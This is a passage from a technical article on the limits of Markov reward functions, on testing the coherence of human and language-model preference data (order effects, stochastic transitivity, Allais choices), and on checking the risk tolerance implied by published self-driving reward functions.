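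In a second counterexample, the designer wants the system to choose a particular action in a state it never reaches. Policies that differ only in that state produce identical behaviour, so every reward function gives them the same return. Bowling and colleagues exclude such goals by assuming that people care only about what happens, and one of Pitis's axioms has the same effect. This assumption is reasonable for a coffee machine but more debatable for a safety requirement, because a developer may care what a system would do in an emergency that never occurs in training.

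Abel and colleagues also give polynomial-time algorithms that find a suitable Markov reward or establish that none exists. A developer can check a goal this way before training, but only in a finite environment with known dynamics.

These limits mostly concern rankings of policies. If the goal is a single deterministic policy that depends only on the current state, a Markov reward for it always exists, such as +1 for each action the policy would take and −1 for any other. Skalse and Abate (2024) argue in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that a full ranking is the better standard, because training in complex environments rarely finds the best policy. The reward function then has to compare the imperfect policies that training does produce.

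### Several objectives and aversion to risk

Many goals combine several rewards, such as speed, comfort and safety. Skalse and Abate prove that one Markov reward can reproduce a ranking based on several only if the ranking amounts to a weighted sum of them. Apart from degenerate cases, this rules out four natural rules:

- maximise the first reward and use the second only to break ties
- maximise whichever reward is lowest
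- reach as many thresholds as possible
- maximise one reward while keeping another above a threshold.

No weighted sum of the passenger and pedestrian scores can express the second rule. Suppose policy A scores 10 for passengers and 0 for pedestrians, policy B scores 0 and 10, and a coin toss between them scores 5 and 5 on average. Under the rule, the coin toss is better than either policy. But any weighted sum puts the coin toss exactly halfway between A and B, so it can't score higher than both.

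Skalse and Abate compare their result to a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. He showed that if a group and each of its members maximise expected utility, and the group is indifferent whenever every member is, then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities. A developer who wants one reward function to protect whichever of several stakeholders is worst off therefore has to give up part of that aim or use a different kind of objective.

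Thresholds on averages also conflict with independence. Suppose a car should make as much progress as possible with at most a 1% chance of a crash. Driving slowly gives progress 5 and no crashes. Driving fast gives progress 8 but a 2% chance of a crash, which exceeds the limit, so slow driving is better. If a coin toss now decides whether the car drives or stays parked, fast driving has a 1% chance of a crash and an average progress of 4, compared with 2.5 for slow driving, so the preference reverses. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that such constraints can violate independence, and a variation of it to show that they can violate continuity.

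Risk aversion causes a different problem. Skalse and Abate give the example of preferring a guaranteed return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or 0, even though the gamble averages 5.5. Ranking lotteries by the average square root of the return gives this preference, since √5 is about 2.24 and half of √11 is about 1.66. This ranking satisfies all four vNM axioms, because the square root of the return is a utility function over trajectories.

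However, square-root utility over returns fails temporal γ-indifference. Without discounting, adding a step worth 4 before three futures worth 0, 5 and 12 shrinks the utility gap between the first two from 2.24 to √9 − √4 = 1, or 45% of its original size. The gap between the first and third shrinks from 3.46 to √16 − √4 = 2, or 58%. The axiom requires both gaps to shrink by the same factor, γ(t), so it is violated. Skalse and Abate prove more generally that, for a fixed discount, a transformed return can be expressed as a Markov reward only if the transformation just rescales and shifts the return.

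Exponential utility, 1 − exp(−αG), is an exception when discounts can depend on the step. It is a standard model of risk aversion, with α setting the degree of aversion. For an undiscounted return, putting a step with reward r before a future with utility u gives a total utility of (1 − exp(−αr)) + exp(−αr)·u. This has the form in the theorem, with exp(−αr) as the discount. If r is negative, the discount exceeds 1, which Bowling and colleagues exclude but Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh allow.

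Some risk-averse goals break more than one axiom. Bowling and colleagues describe a system that receives a reward of 0 or 1 at random and then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1, with a penalty on the variance of the total. Suppose the score is the mean minus three times the variance. Always choosing 1 scores 1.5 − 0.75 = 0.75, whereas choosing the opposite of the first reward always gives a total of 1 and so scores 1. The best policy therefore needs to remember the first reward. Recording that reward in the state makes the policy expressible, but the penalty still violates independence. Because a certain 2 is better than a certain 0, independence requires an even chance of 2 or 0 to be better than a certain 0 as well, but it scores 1 − 3 = −2, which is worse.

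Skalse and Abate also consider goals about what a system could do, such as "You should always be able to return to the start." A robot can satisfy this goal without ever returning, so its trajectory alone doesn't show whether it complied. They find that Markov rewards typically can't express such goals either.

### Putting safety first

Refusing all risk of a crash violates the continuity axiom. In the 1950s, Melvin Hausner showed that the expected-utility theorem still holds without this axiom, but with utilities that are lists of numbers instead of single numbers. The lists are compared lexicographically, so a later number matters only when all earlier ones tie.

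*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) applies this to reinforcement learning. Under its "Safety First" axiom, one outcome is unsafe, and any lottery with a chance of it is worse than any safe lottery. If the remaining axioms hold, and continuity holds among safe outcomes, two numbers per outcome are enough to represent the preferences. A safe outcome with ordinary utility v gets (0, v), and the unsafe outcome gets (−1, 0). For any lottery, the average of the first number is then minus the probability of the unsafe outcome, and the average of the second is the average ordinary utility, with the unsafe outcome counted as 0.

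In the driving example, the 90% gamble has value (−0.1, 9) and staying parked has value (0, 0), so the car stays parked. It would stay parked even if the chance of a crash were one in a billion. The second number matters only when both options carry the same risk. If success and parking each come with a one-in-a-million chance of a crash, success still ranks higher, so independence holds, unlike with a crash return of −∞.

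Shakerinava and colleagues use a version of memorylessness to extend the theorem to sequences, and the multipliers on future utility become matrices. They also prove that some optimal policy is deterministic, depends only on the current state, and is the same for every starting state. Constrained objectives lack these guarantees and may require random choices. The proof assumes that every diagonal entry of the matrices is below 1, but in their safety model the entry for safety equals 1. The result as stated therefore doesn't cover that model, though it probably extends to tasks that are certain to end.

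Strict priorities suit only goals that allow no trade-offs, which may be uncommon. An ordinary reward may also be enough in a known, fixed environment. Suppose any two available policies either have the same crash probability or differ by at least 0.001, and their other rewards differ by at most 10. A crash penalty above 10,000 then ranks the policies the same way as putting safety first. The required penalty grows as the differences in risk shrink, so a penalty chosen for one environment may fail in another.

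### Should goals satisfy the axioms?

If a goal violates an axiom, the designer can revise the goal or reject the axiom. The traditional defence of the axioms is the money-pump argument, which is meant to show that anyone who violates them can lose money and get nothing in return.

The argument is simplest for transitivity. Suppose someone prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to chocolate, and chocolate to an apple. The argument assumes that this person will pay a little to swap an item for one they prefer, and that a trader can offer the three swaps in turn. Starting with an apple, the person pays for chocolate, then for a banana, and then for the apple again. The argument also assumes that it is irrational to pay for a series of trades that ends where it began. A person who sees all three offers coming could refuse the first, so the argument needs a further premise about how people plan.

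The argument for completeness needs more care, because a missing preference doesn't force anyone to trade. Imagine a tenant with no preference between a city flat and a country cottage. Raising the flat's rent by £10 doesn't settle the matter, so the tenant isn't merely indifferent. If the flat and the cottage were exactly equal, any increase would favour the cottage. The argument then has five premises:

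1. The tenant prefers the flat at the old rent to the flat at the new rent, and has no preference between the cottage and either of these.
2. If someone has no preference between two options, it is rational to choose either.
3. Whether a choice is rational depends only on what is still available, and not on options turned down earlier.
4. The tenant can swap the flat at the old rent for the cottage, and then the cottage for the flat at the new rent.
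5. It is irrational to make a foreseeable series of choices that ends with something worse than what one could have kept.

The first four premises imply that each swap is rational. But the swaps together leave the tenant in the same flat at a higher rent, which the fifth premise rules out. The argument is supposed to show that rational preferences have no gaps.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that people with incomplete preferences can avoid the loss if they follow the rule of never choosing an option worse than one they previously turned down. A tenant who follows this rule after giving up the flat at the old rent keeps the cottage. Doing so doesn't mean choosing a less preferred option, because the tenant doesn't prefer the flat at the new rent to the cottage. Thornley thus rejects the third premise without changing the tenant's preferences.

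A defender of the argument can reply that the rule gives the past too much influence. Under the rule, two tenants in identical cottages with identical offers may have to choose differently because one used to live in the flat. The coffee drinker's choices also depend on the past, but the first coffee is part of the outcome. A flat the tenant has given up makes no difference to where the tenant lives now.

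Another reply is that someone who can't weigh two standards against each other may still plan under uncertainty as if they could. Suppose they prefer one option to another only if it is better on both standards, and a coin toss determines which of two offers they get. One offer gains 3 on the first standard and loses 1 on the second, and the other does the reverse. Neither is better than declining, but a plan to accept whichever offer arrives gains an average of 1 on each standard, so they should prefer that plan before the toss. Someone who gave the two standards equal weight would act the same way. More generally, if a person can randomise between plans, any plan that can't be improved on one standard without doing worse on the other maximises some weighted sum of the two.

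This reply shows that careful planning can look like complete preferences within one decision problem, but not that the same weights must apply in the next problem or that the tenant must have a view about flats and cottages. Avoiding a sure loss therefore doesn't seem to require complete preferences, and Bowling and colleagues note that some versions of utility theory omit the completeness axiom.

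A single numerical reward can't leave options unranked, however. Suppose raters split evenly between the cottage and the flat at either rent, but choose the lower rent 95% of the time when they compare the two flats. No set of Bradley–Terry scores fits all three results. With equal numbers of each comparison, the best fit places the cottage halfway between the flats. It predicts that 66% of raters will choose the lower-rent flat over the cottage, instead of 50%, and that 79% will choose the lower-rent flat over the higher-rent one, instead of 95%. The fitted reward function ranks all three options, although the raters had no settled view about the cottage.

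## Testing the preferences from which a reward is learned

Fitting a reward imposes an order on any set of comparisons, as the example of the flats and the cottage showed. A developer who wants to know whether the source preferences are coherent therefore has to test the comparisons themselves. The same tests work on a pairwise judge.

Ordinary preference data often can't support these tests. A cycle requires at least three options, so none can appear if each prompt has only two responses. If raters rank four or more responses, the ranking format rules out cycles. A developer usually needs a special set of comparisons in which raters compare every pair from the same few options, several times and in both orders.

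### Order effects

The simplest test shows each pair twice, with the options swapped the second time, and counts how often the same option wins. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) uses it to score language models on completeness. One question offers $100 today or $105 tomorrow. A model violates completeness if its choice changes with the order or if it answers that the options can't be compared. This score combines two different faults, because always picking the first option is not the same as being unable to compare the two.

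Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, isolate the effect of position by offering the same thing twice. They had twelve models choose between investment portfolios, each described by an expected return and a standard deviation, and answer with a single letter. In 170 of the questions, options A and B were identical. The score is

1 − |P(A) − P(B)| / (P(A) + P(B)),

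which is 1 for an even split and 0 for a model that always gives the same letter. Nine of the twelve models scored below 0.1. The habit does no harm when the options are identical, but it can decide the choice when they are nearly equal.

If position adds a constant to the log-odds, a developer can remove it by averaging the log-odds from the two orders. Suppose the better option leads by 1 in reward, and being listed first is worth 2. The better option then wins 95% of the time when listed first (log-odds of 1 + 2 = 3) and 27% of the time when listed second (log-odds of 1 − 2 = −1). The average of 3 and −1 is 1, the true lead. Averaging the two percentages instead gives 61%, which corresponds to a lead of only 0.45. Balancing the order in the training data therefore stops position from favouring either option, but makes the fitted differences too small.

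The order in which options are presented can also change a whole ranking. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) gave five language models pairs of short descriptions of wrongdoing and had them pick the worse one. Each description violated one of seven moral principles, such as loyalty, fairness or care for people's physical safety. They tested all 21 pairs of principles with six sets of descriptions of decreasing severity, which gave 30 combinations of model and severity. In 26 of them, swapping the options within each pair changed the ranking of the principles or the way the choices failed to form one. In one set, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst violation in one order and sixth of seven in the other.

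### Cycles and stochastic transitivity

A single cycle in the data is weak evidence that a rater's preferences are intransitive. If three options are equally good and a rater picks at random, comparing each pair once produces a cycle a quarter of the time. Researchers therefore define transitivity in terms of choice probabilities, which they estimate by repeating each comparison or, with some language models, read directly from the probabilities of the two possible answers.

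Write p(A, B) for the probability of choosing A over B, and suppose that p(A, B) and p(B, C) are both at least 1/2.

- Weak stochastic transitivity requires p(A, C) to be at least 1/2.
- Strong stochastic transitivity requires p(A, C) to be at least as large as the larger of the other two.

The Bradley–Terry model implies the strong condition. The reward gap between A and C is the sum of the gaps from A to B and from B to C, so it is at least as large as either. The model also determines the exact probability that A beats C from the other two probabilities, because the odds multiply. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, the odds of A against C are 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, so A beats C about 69% of the time.

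A developer can score a dataset by the share of triples that satisfy a condition. For the strong condition, it also helps to measure the average shortfall, which is how far p(A, C) falls below the larger of the other two probabilities, counting triples that pass as zero.

A third condition covers choices that come from several consistent rankings, such as those of different people. Any ranking of three options agrees with one or two of the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so if every choice follows some consistent ranking, the probabilities of the three statements must add up to between 1 and 2. This condition is also sufficient for three options, but larger sets need further conditions.

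The conditions can come apart, as these examples show:

| p(A, B) | p(B, C) | p(A, C) | Weak | Strong | Mix of rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.69 | passes | passes | passes |
| 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.61 | passes | fails | passes |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 | passes | fails | fails |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 | fails | fails | passes |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 | fails | fails | fails |

Wasson and colleagues applied similar tests to their 60 sets of choices (five models, six severities and two orders). A single ranking fitted 36 sets in the weak sense. Only 8 sets met a stricter standard, which requires the model to follow the ranking with at least 90% probability in every pair, and GPT-5.2 produced 6 of those. A mix of rankings could explain 13 sets. If the favourite in each of the 21 pairs were decided by a coin toss, a consistent ranking would appear in about one set in 400, so the choices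 are far from random. But they still fall well short of the stable scale of values that a single reward function presupposes.

Averaging hid most of this. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's probabilities over all severities and both orders, four of the five models passed both the weak test and the mixture test and ranked the principles almost identically. For three of those four, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from the individual sets.

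For example, suppose that in one set p(A, B) = 0.9, p(B, C) = 0.9 and p(A, C) = 0.4, which is a cycle. In another set, the same probabilities are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.9, which is a cycle in the opposite direction. Both sets fail all three conditions. But the averages are all 0.65, which pass all three conditions and rank A above B above C, an order that neither set supports. A developer should therefore run the tests before pooling over wordings, orders or topics.

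Models do much better when the options are simple. In Buchanan and Foster's portfolio choices, the share of triples with a consistent ranking ranged from 0.857 for Claude 4.5 Haiku to 1.000 for four other models. The score counts only triples in which the first two choices imply the third, so choosing at random would score about 0.5. The design helps explain the contrast with the moral choices, since each portfolio consists of two numbers and the researchers removed the effect of position before scoring.

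Judges whose preferences are nearly transitive can still disagree about which option is better. Buchanan and Foster fit each model's choices with the utility μ − β(σ² + μ²), where μ is the expected return, σ is the standard deviation and β measures aversion to risk. They estimate β at 0.003 for Qwen 3 14B and 0.011 for Ministral 3 8B, whose transitivity scores are 0.983 and 0.994. Suppose one portfolio has a 5% return and a standard deviation of 10%, and another has 10% and 30%. With Qwen's β, their utilities are about 4.6 and 7.0, so the riskier portfolio is better. With Ministral's, they are about 3.6 and −1.0, so the safer one is better. A developer who used these models as judges would get a different reward function from each.

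### A cycle that disappears in the fit

Suppose raters choose A over B, B over C and C over A, each 60% of the time. These choices violate weak stochastic transitivity, because raters should choose A over C at least half the time but do so only 40% of the time.

Training fits Bradley–Terry scores by adjusting them until each option's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. Option A beats B in 60% of their comparisons, B beats C in 60%, and C beats A in 60%. With each pair compared equally often, every option wins half of its comparisons. Equal scores predict this, and because the loss is convex, the only other solutions add the same constant to all three scores. The fitted model therefore gives A, B and C the same reward, which satisfies transitivity only because fitting has removed the cycle.

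The cycle is hard to detect from the training loss. With equal scores, the loss is log 2, or 0.693 per comparison, while a model that predicted all three 60% rates correctly would have a loss of 0.673. That gap of 0.02 is easy to mistake for ordinary disagreement between raters. The fitted scores would still be equal if all three rates were 100%.

Unequal sampling makes the problem worse. If the developer collects three times as many comparisons of A with B as of each other pair, A wins 55% of its comparisons, C wins 50% and B wins 45%. The best fit then ranks A above C above B, with gaps of about 0.11. It predicts that A beats C 53% of the time, although raters chose C 60% of the time. This ranking comes from how often each pair was compared, but reinforcement learning would optimize for it as if it were a preference.

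Repeated comparisons can distinguish a real cycle of preferences from noise, but a weak cycle needs many of them. With 100 comparisons of a pair, a true preference rate of 60% is only two standard errors from an even split. A developer who finds such a cycle can collect more data, separate the data by rater, or use a method that learns from cyclic preferences without fitting a reward function.

### Adding an irrelevant option

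Independence of irrelevant alternatives, which differs from the vNM independence axiom, requires the odds of choosing A over B to stay the same when a third option is added to the menu. The usual extension of the Bradley–Terry model to larger menus satisfies this condition, because the odds are exp(r_A − r_B) whatever else is available. Developers rely on it when they have raters pick the best of several responses and then treat each choice as a set of pairwise comparisons.

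Buchanan and Foster tested whether a model's choice between two portfolios, A and B, changes when a third is added that has a lower return and a higher risk than both. The score is 2/(1 + exp(|D|)), where D is the change in the log-odds of choosing A over B, so it equals 1 when the odds do not change. The scores ranged from 0.122 for Gemma 4 31B to 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B. If the shift were the same for every set of portfolios, these scores would mean that the odds changed by factors of about 15 and 1.2, respectively.

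Comparing the models requires care because they differ in overall sensitivity. By the paper's estimates, one extra percentage point of expected return moves the log-odds by 1.48 for Gemma and by 0.039 for Llama. Adding the useless third option has about the same effect as a change in expected return of 1.8 percentage points for Gemma and 4.1 for Llama, so Llama, which had the better score, moved further relative to its sensitivity.

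Buchanan and Foster point out that failures of this kind mostly affect the strength of preferences rather than their order. Strength still matters for a reward model because reinforcement learning uses the size of reward differences. If a judge's reward differences change with the menu, the rewards depend on which options the developer happened to show together.

### The Allais choices

The best-known evidence against the vNM independence axiom comes from the economist Maurice Allais, who published his examples in 1953. In the usual modern version, people face two choices:

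| Option | $5 million | $1 million | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| B | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| C | 0% | 11% | 89% |
| D | 10% | 0% | 90% |

Many people choose A over B and D over C. Let u₅, u₁ and u₀ be the rewards for the three prizes. Preferring A to B means

u₁ > 0.10u₅ + 0.89u₁ + 0.01u₀, so 0.11u₁ > 0.10u₅ + 0.01u₀.

Preferring D to C means

0.10u₅ + 0.90u₀ > 0.11u₁ + 0.89u₀, so 0.10u₅ + 0.01u₀ > 0.11u₁.

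The two results contradict each other. No reward over the prizes reproduces both choices, however much people value money or dislike risk.

Both choices contain the same smaller choice. With probability 11%, the person gets either $1 million for certain or a 10/11 chance of $5 million, depending on which option they picked. In the other 89% of cases, both options pay $1 million in the first choice and nothing in the second. The independence axiom requires the person to ignore this 89% when choosing.

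Fitting a reward over prizes to such data removes the violation, much as it removed the cycle. The expected reward of A minus that of B always equals the expected reward of C minus that of D. If 60% of people choose A in the first problem and 60% choose D in the second, the best fit sets both differences to zero and predicts an even split in each problem.

One way to keep the pattern is to use a network that scores the text of each gamble, since it can score A above B and D above C. This treats the gambles themselves as outcomes, so the scores no longer show how much risk a prize is worth. Alternatively, the developer can include feelings in the outcomes, so that getting nothing after turning down a certain million counts as worse than getting nothing otherwise. The contradiction then disappears, because getting nothing no longer has a single utility u₀. This is like adding the first coffee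 to the state, but with enough such distinctions, any choices satisfy the axioms.

Choice noise complicates the test. *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (Echenique and Tserenjigmid, 2026) studies the common ratio effect, a simpler relative of the Allais choices. A person chooses between a sure payment A and a gamble B, and then between C and D, which are A and B with every chance of winning multiplied by the same fraction. Expected utility requires the same ranking both times, but many people choose A and then D.

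Suppose a person who maximises expected utility prefers A to B by 2 units and chooses with Bradley–Terry noise. If C and D are the same gambles with a quarter of the chance of winning, the person prefers C to D by only 0.5 units. They choose A over B 88% of the time but C over D only 62% of the time. Asked once about each pair, they give the Allais-like answers A and D with probability 33% and the opposite answers B and C with probability 7%, so the violations look systematic even though the underlying preferences contain none.

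What Echenique and Tserenjigmid call the weak paired choice test compares the two percentages, and it therefore finds violations too easily under this kind of noise. Their strong test requires only that the same side be chosen more than half the time in both problems. The person above passes, with 88% and 62%. Applied to 143 earlier studies, the strong test still finds the common ratio effect in 41% and the reverse effect in 7%. An earlier survey counted 78% of the same studies as consistent with the common ratio effect, so noise may account for much of the older evidence, but apparently not all of it. In a recent experiment with a wider range of payoffs and probabilities, each effect appears in only 10% of cases, which suggests that researchers often chose numbers that bring the effect out.

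The strong test can still mislead when the data combine choices from people who have different preferences and choose noisily. Suppose 60% of people prefer A by 2 units of utility and 40% prefer B by 10. A then wins 53% of the choices. If the chances of winning fall to a tenth, the differences in utility shrink to 0.2 and 1, and C, the scaled-down version of A, wins only 44%. The majority reverses even though everyone maximises expected utility, apart from noise. Echenique and Tserenjigmid prove their result for several models of random choice, so a developer needs some reason to think that one of those models fits the raters.

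Tak and colleagues score language models on independence by the share of cases in which adding a common lottery leaves the ranking of the options unchanged. One of their questions compares a 67% chance of $30 with a 67% chance of $20, with both options paying $10 otherwise. The prompt also instructs the model to maximise its monetary gain. No reasonable attitude to risk favours the $20 option, so the question tests whether a model can recognise the better gamble more than whether its own attitude to risk satisfies the axiom. A model could therefore pass and still give the Allais answers, which violate independence.

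Tak and colleagues found that models that write out their reasoning before answering complied with the four vNM axioms more often than models that answer at once. The result held across model families and sizes. Making a model act or sound emotional lowered its compliance slightly. Reasoning might also have made models more consistent in the moral choices, where Wasson and colleagues turned it off to read the answer probabilities directly.

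### Noise, several orderings or different people

When choices fail a test, the remedy depends on the cause. Random error calls for more data, disagreement between people calls for a decision about whose preferences count, and a judge that switches between standards may need clearer instructions.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested whether noise around a single ranking could explain why seven open-weight language models choose inconsistently. Each model compared all pairs of 50 items in each of four tasks: which joke is funnier, which person a runaway car should sacrifice, which city has more people, and which isotope has the longer half-life. They used four wordings, presented each pair in both orders, and sampled each question repeatedly.

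The test first calculates each item's average win rate and fits the increasing curve that best predicts a comparison's result from the difference between the two items' averages. It then simulates 1,000 datasets from this curve, each with as many comparisons as the real data, and compares the average shortfall from strong stochastic transitivity in the real and simulated data. The two shortfalls should be similar if a single ranking with independent noise fully explains the real data.

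The real shortfall was larger for every model and task, even within a single wording and order. The typical excess was smallest for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations, at 0.0002, which is statistically detectable but too small to matter in practice. It was largest for OLMo 3 7B on the runaway car, at 0.092, which means that probabilities fell short by an extra 9 percentage points on average.

Chawla and colleagues suggest that each model contains several consistent rankings and switches between them from answer to answer. They fit a mixture of up to five Bradley–Terry models, each with some added guessing. In most cases, the mixture predicted unseen pairs at least as well as a single Bradley–Terry model did, with the largest gains on the runaway car and the half-lives.

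The evidence for several rankings is weaker than the evidence against simple noise. The excess shortfall for OLMo 3 7B on half-lives was 0.077, among the five largest, yet the mixture model yielded only one ranking. The mixture model also leaves out wording and presentation order, so some of the rankings may reflect those. Wasson and colleagues tested each order separately, without assuming a particular formula, and found that a mix of rankings could explain only 13 of their 60 sets.

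Some comparisons may also be harder than others. Si (2026), in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, gives the example in the third row of the table above. A person who ranks A above B above C, but finds A and C hard to compare, could choose A over B and B over C 90% of the time, and A over C only 60% of the time. No mix of consistent rankings can produce these numbers, because the probabilities of choosing A over B, B over C and C over A add up to 2.2, and under any such mix they add up to at most 2. Someone with a single ranking can therefore violate the strong condition without changing standards. This makes Chawla and colleagues' conclusion that no single ordering can explain their data too strong, though it holds if noise affects every comparison alike.

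In human data, pooling different people's preferences is often enough to produce a cycle, even when no rater makes a mistake. The 60% cycle can arise from only five raters, each with a consistent ranking. Two rank A above B above C, and the others have the orders B–C–A, C–A–B and C–B–A. Three of the five then prefer A to B, three prefer B to C, and three prefer C to A.

Si finds the same effect in a real experiment on snacks, which Clithero published in 2018. Participants chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's over fruit snacks 58% of the time, and KitKat over fruit snacks 61% of the time. The last figure should be at least 84% under strong stochastic transitivity. But Si shows that four groups with fixed tastes reproduce all three numbers exactly:

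| Share of people | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 58% | KitKat, M&M's, fruit snacks |
| 23% | fruit snacks, KitKat, M&M's |
| 16% | fruit snacks, M&M's, KitKat |
| 3% | KitKat, fruit snacks, M&M's |

Si then tests this explanation on the whole experiment and on a second experiment about which images look alike. The test measures how far the observed percentages are from the nearest set that a mix of consistent people could produce, and whether sampling error could explain the distance. In both experiments, differences between people explained the data better than hard comparisons did. This doesn't prove that every participant was consistent, because a 60% share can mean that everyone chooses A 60% of the time or that 60% of people always choose A. Only repeated choices by the same person can distinguish these cases.

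A reward model fitted to the snack data would get one of the three comparisons wrong. Fitting matches the model's predicted wins to the actual wins, so if each comparison appears equally often, the model ranks the options by their average win rate. This is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count. KitKat wins 72.5% of its comparisons, fruit snacks 40.5% and M&M's 37%. The model therefore ranks fruit snacks above M&M's, although 58% of choices between the two favored M&M's. If the developer left KitKat out of the data, the order of the other two would reverse. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2024) examines this link with the Borda count and uses the term "hidden context" for differences that affect raters' choices but don't appear in the data.

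The Borda ranking is a defensible compromise, since it gives weight to the people who like M&M's least. But the developer chooses this voting rule over others by default when fitting the model. The same applies to more serious disagreements. When Chawla and colleagues fitted their mixture to human answers about the runaway car, the largest component, with 59% of the weight, favored children and pregnant women. Another, with 26%, favored doctors and executives over them. A single reward would blend the two. Recording which rater made each choice at least lets a developer see the conflict and decide what to do about it.

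### Choices mix goals with beliefs

All these tests use choices as evidence of what people want, but choices also depend on what people believe. In the driving example, success returns 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50, and the stated chance of success is 90%. A rater who shares these values but thinks the chance is 80% expects 8 − 10 = −2 from setting off, and so prefers to stay parked. A rater who accepts the 90% but values a crash at −100 expects 9 − 10 = −1 and makes the same choice. A developer who assumes that both raters accept the stated chance will mistake the first rater's pessimism for a stronger dislike of crashes and build that error into the fitted reward.

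The earlier example of the two clips near a brick wall has the same structure. Raters who prefer the car that escapes rely on a belief that the other car is about to crash, which the clip doesn't show. The regret-based model's better fit suggests that such expectations influence real choices. If an expectation is wrong, the error carries over into the learned reward.

False beliefs can be consistent, and transitivity and independence tests will not find them when they are. They can also produce inconsistencies that look like conflicting values. In the city task of Chawla and colleagues, the mixture split DeepSeek-R1 14B's answers into several rankings. Two of them placed Denver, the 19th largest city in the United States, third, and the dominant one placed it 41st. These differences do not reflect conflicting values, because the question has a correct answer. When raters compare medical advice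 or code, a developer can separate false beliefs from conflicting values by also recording what each rater believes about the facts, or by checking the facts first and showing raters the result with both responses.

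## Testing a reward function on standard trajectories and gambles

The preferences implied by a fitted reward function are coherent, but developers still need to check whether they are the right ones before training. Decision theory helps here because the continuity axiom guarantees an indifference point, which a developer can calculate for any reward function and compare with the risk that people accept. Knox and colleagues made this comparison one of eight checks for reward functions and applied it to published reward functions for self-driving cars.

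### Comparing two trajectories

The simplest check is whether a reward function ranks two trajectories the same way everyone does. If people consider trajectory A worse than trajectory B, then the return G(A) should be less than G(B). A single mismatch reveals a flaw, and the flaw is serious if people's preference is strong. Knox and colleagues chose this kind of test because people find it hard to score trajectories in a way that fits utility theory, but can often easily say which of two is better.

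One test for driving compares a car that drives normally until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Presumably everyone would rather leave the car parked, but many reward functions rank the crash higher because they reward progress. In an example from Knox's slides, a car earns +1 for each of four stretches of road and −1 for then crashing, a total of 3, while the parked car earns 0.

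The slides also reproduce a reward function that Min and colleagues published in 2019. It gives up to 1 per step for speed and subtracts 10 for a collision. A car that drives at top speed for more than ten steps and then crashes therefore receives more total reward than a car that stays out of traffic and receives none.

### Measuring risk tolerance

The indifference-point test adds a third trajectory. Let A be the crash, B the parked car and C a successful drive. The indifference point is the probability p that solves

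G(B) = pG(C) + (1−p)G(A).

For returns of −50, 0 and 10, p = 5/6. Rescaling or shifting all three returns doesn't change p, so a developer can use p to compare reward functions that have different units.

Few people have an opinion about a probability of 5/6, so Knox and colleagues convert it into a distance. At the indifference point there are p/(1−p) successful trips for every crash, which here means five. The crash happens halfway, so it adds half a trip:

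distance per collision = (p/(1−p) + 0.5) × trip length.

The driving reward therefore ranks a car above a parked one if it crashes less than once every 5.5 trip lengths, or once every 55 km if a trip is 10 km long.

The calculation also works in reverse. If a developer wants no more than one collision per 100,000 km on 10 km trips, p/(1−p) has to be 9,999.5. With returns of 10 for success and 0 for parking, the return for a crash then has to be about −100,000.

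When the returns are fixed per trip, the tolerance depends on trip length. On 100 km trips, the same returns imply a tolerance of one collision per 550 km. Rewarding distance instead avoids this. If the function gives a reward of k per kilometre and subtracts c for a crash, a trip of L kilometres is worth kL and a crash halfway is worth kL/2 − c. The formula then gives p/(1−p) = c/(kL) − 1/2, and the distance per collision is c/k, whatever the trip length. With k = 1 and c = 50, that is one collision per 50 km. But on trips longer than 100 km, the reward for progress before the crash outweighs the penalty, so the function ranks the crash above parking and no indifference point exists.

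The developer should test the rewards that the training algorithm actually receives. In a set of slides, Knox warns about clipping, using the example of a reward of −1,000,000 for a collision and +1 for reaching the destination. If the training software limits every reward to the range from −1 to 1, the indifference point falls from almost 1 to 1/2, and the car may crash once every 1.5 trips.

Discounting can also make the same rewards imply far more caution. Suppose a successful trip takes 1,000 steps, a crash happens at step 500 and γ = 0.99. The discounted reward is then −0.33 for the crash and 0.0004 for the success. The crash is discounted less because it comes earlier, so p/(1−p) rises from 5 to about 760. Knox and colleagues left discounting out of their calculations, as is usual when specifying tasks that end, although nearly all the papers they examined used it in training.

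### What the tests found in published rewards

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and studied 10 of them closely. Only one of the 10 described its task completely, so they asked the other papers' authors for the missing details. They could calculate returns for 9 of the 10 reward functions, and 7 of those 9 ranked the trip that crashes halfway higher than staying parked.

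One of the two functions that passed, published by Isele and colleagues in 2018, gives 1 for crossing an intersection, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for each step. Ignoring the small step penalty, the indifference point is 10/11, which allows one collision per 10.5 crossings.

None of the nine functions required safer driving than Knox and colleagues estimated for a drunk 16–17-year-old in the United States. They took that age group's rate of police-reported collisions and assumed that alcohol makes a crash 37 times as likely. American society allows sober drivers of that age on the road and bans drunk ones, so the two crash rates give rough bounds on the risk it accepts. Under even the strictest of the nine functions, a car that crashes 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager would be acceptable, a gap too large to be explained by the crudeness of the estimate.

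These results are dated, since the closely studied papers are from 2017 to 2020. One of the seven failing functions was for a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply. The papers used hand-designed rewards, so the survey gives no failure rate for learned reward functions. Knox and colleagues still recommend the same checks for learned functions, because developers usually have no true reward function to compare them with.

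### Heavy penalties and learning to drive

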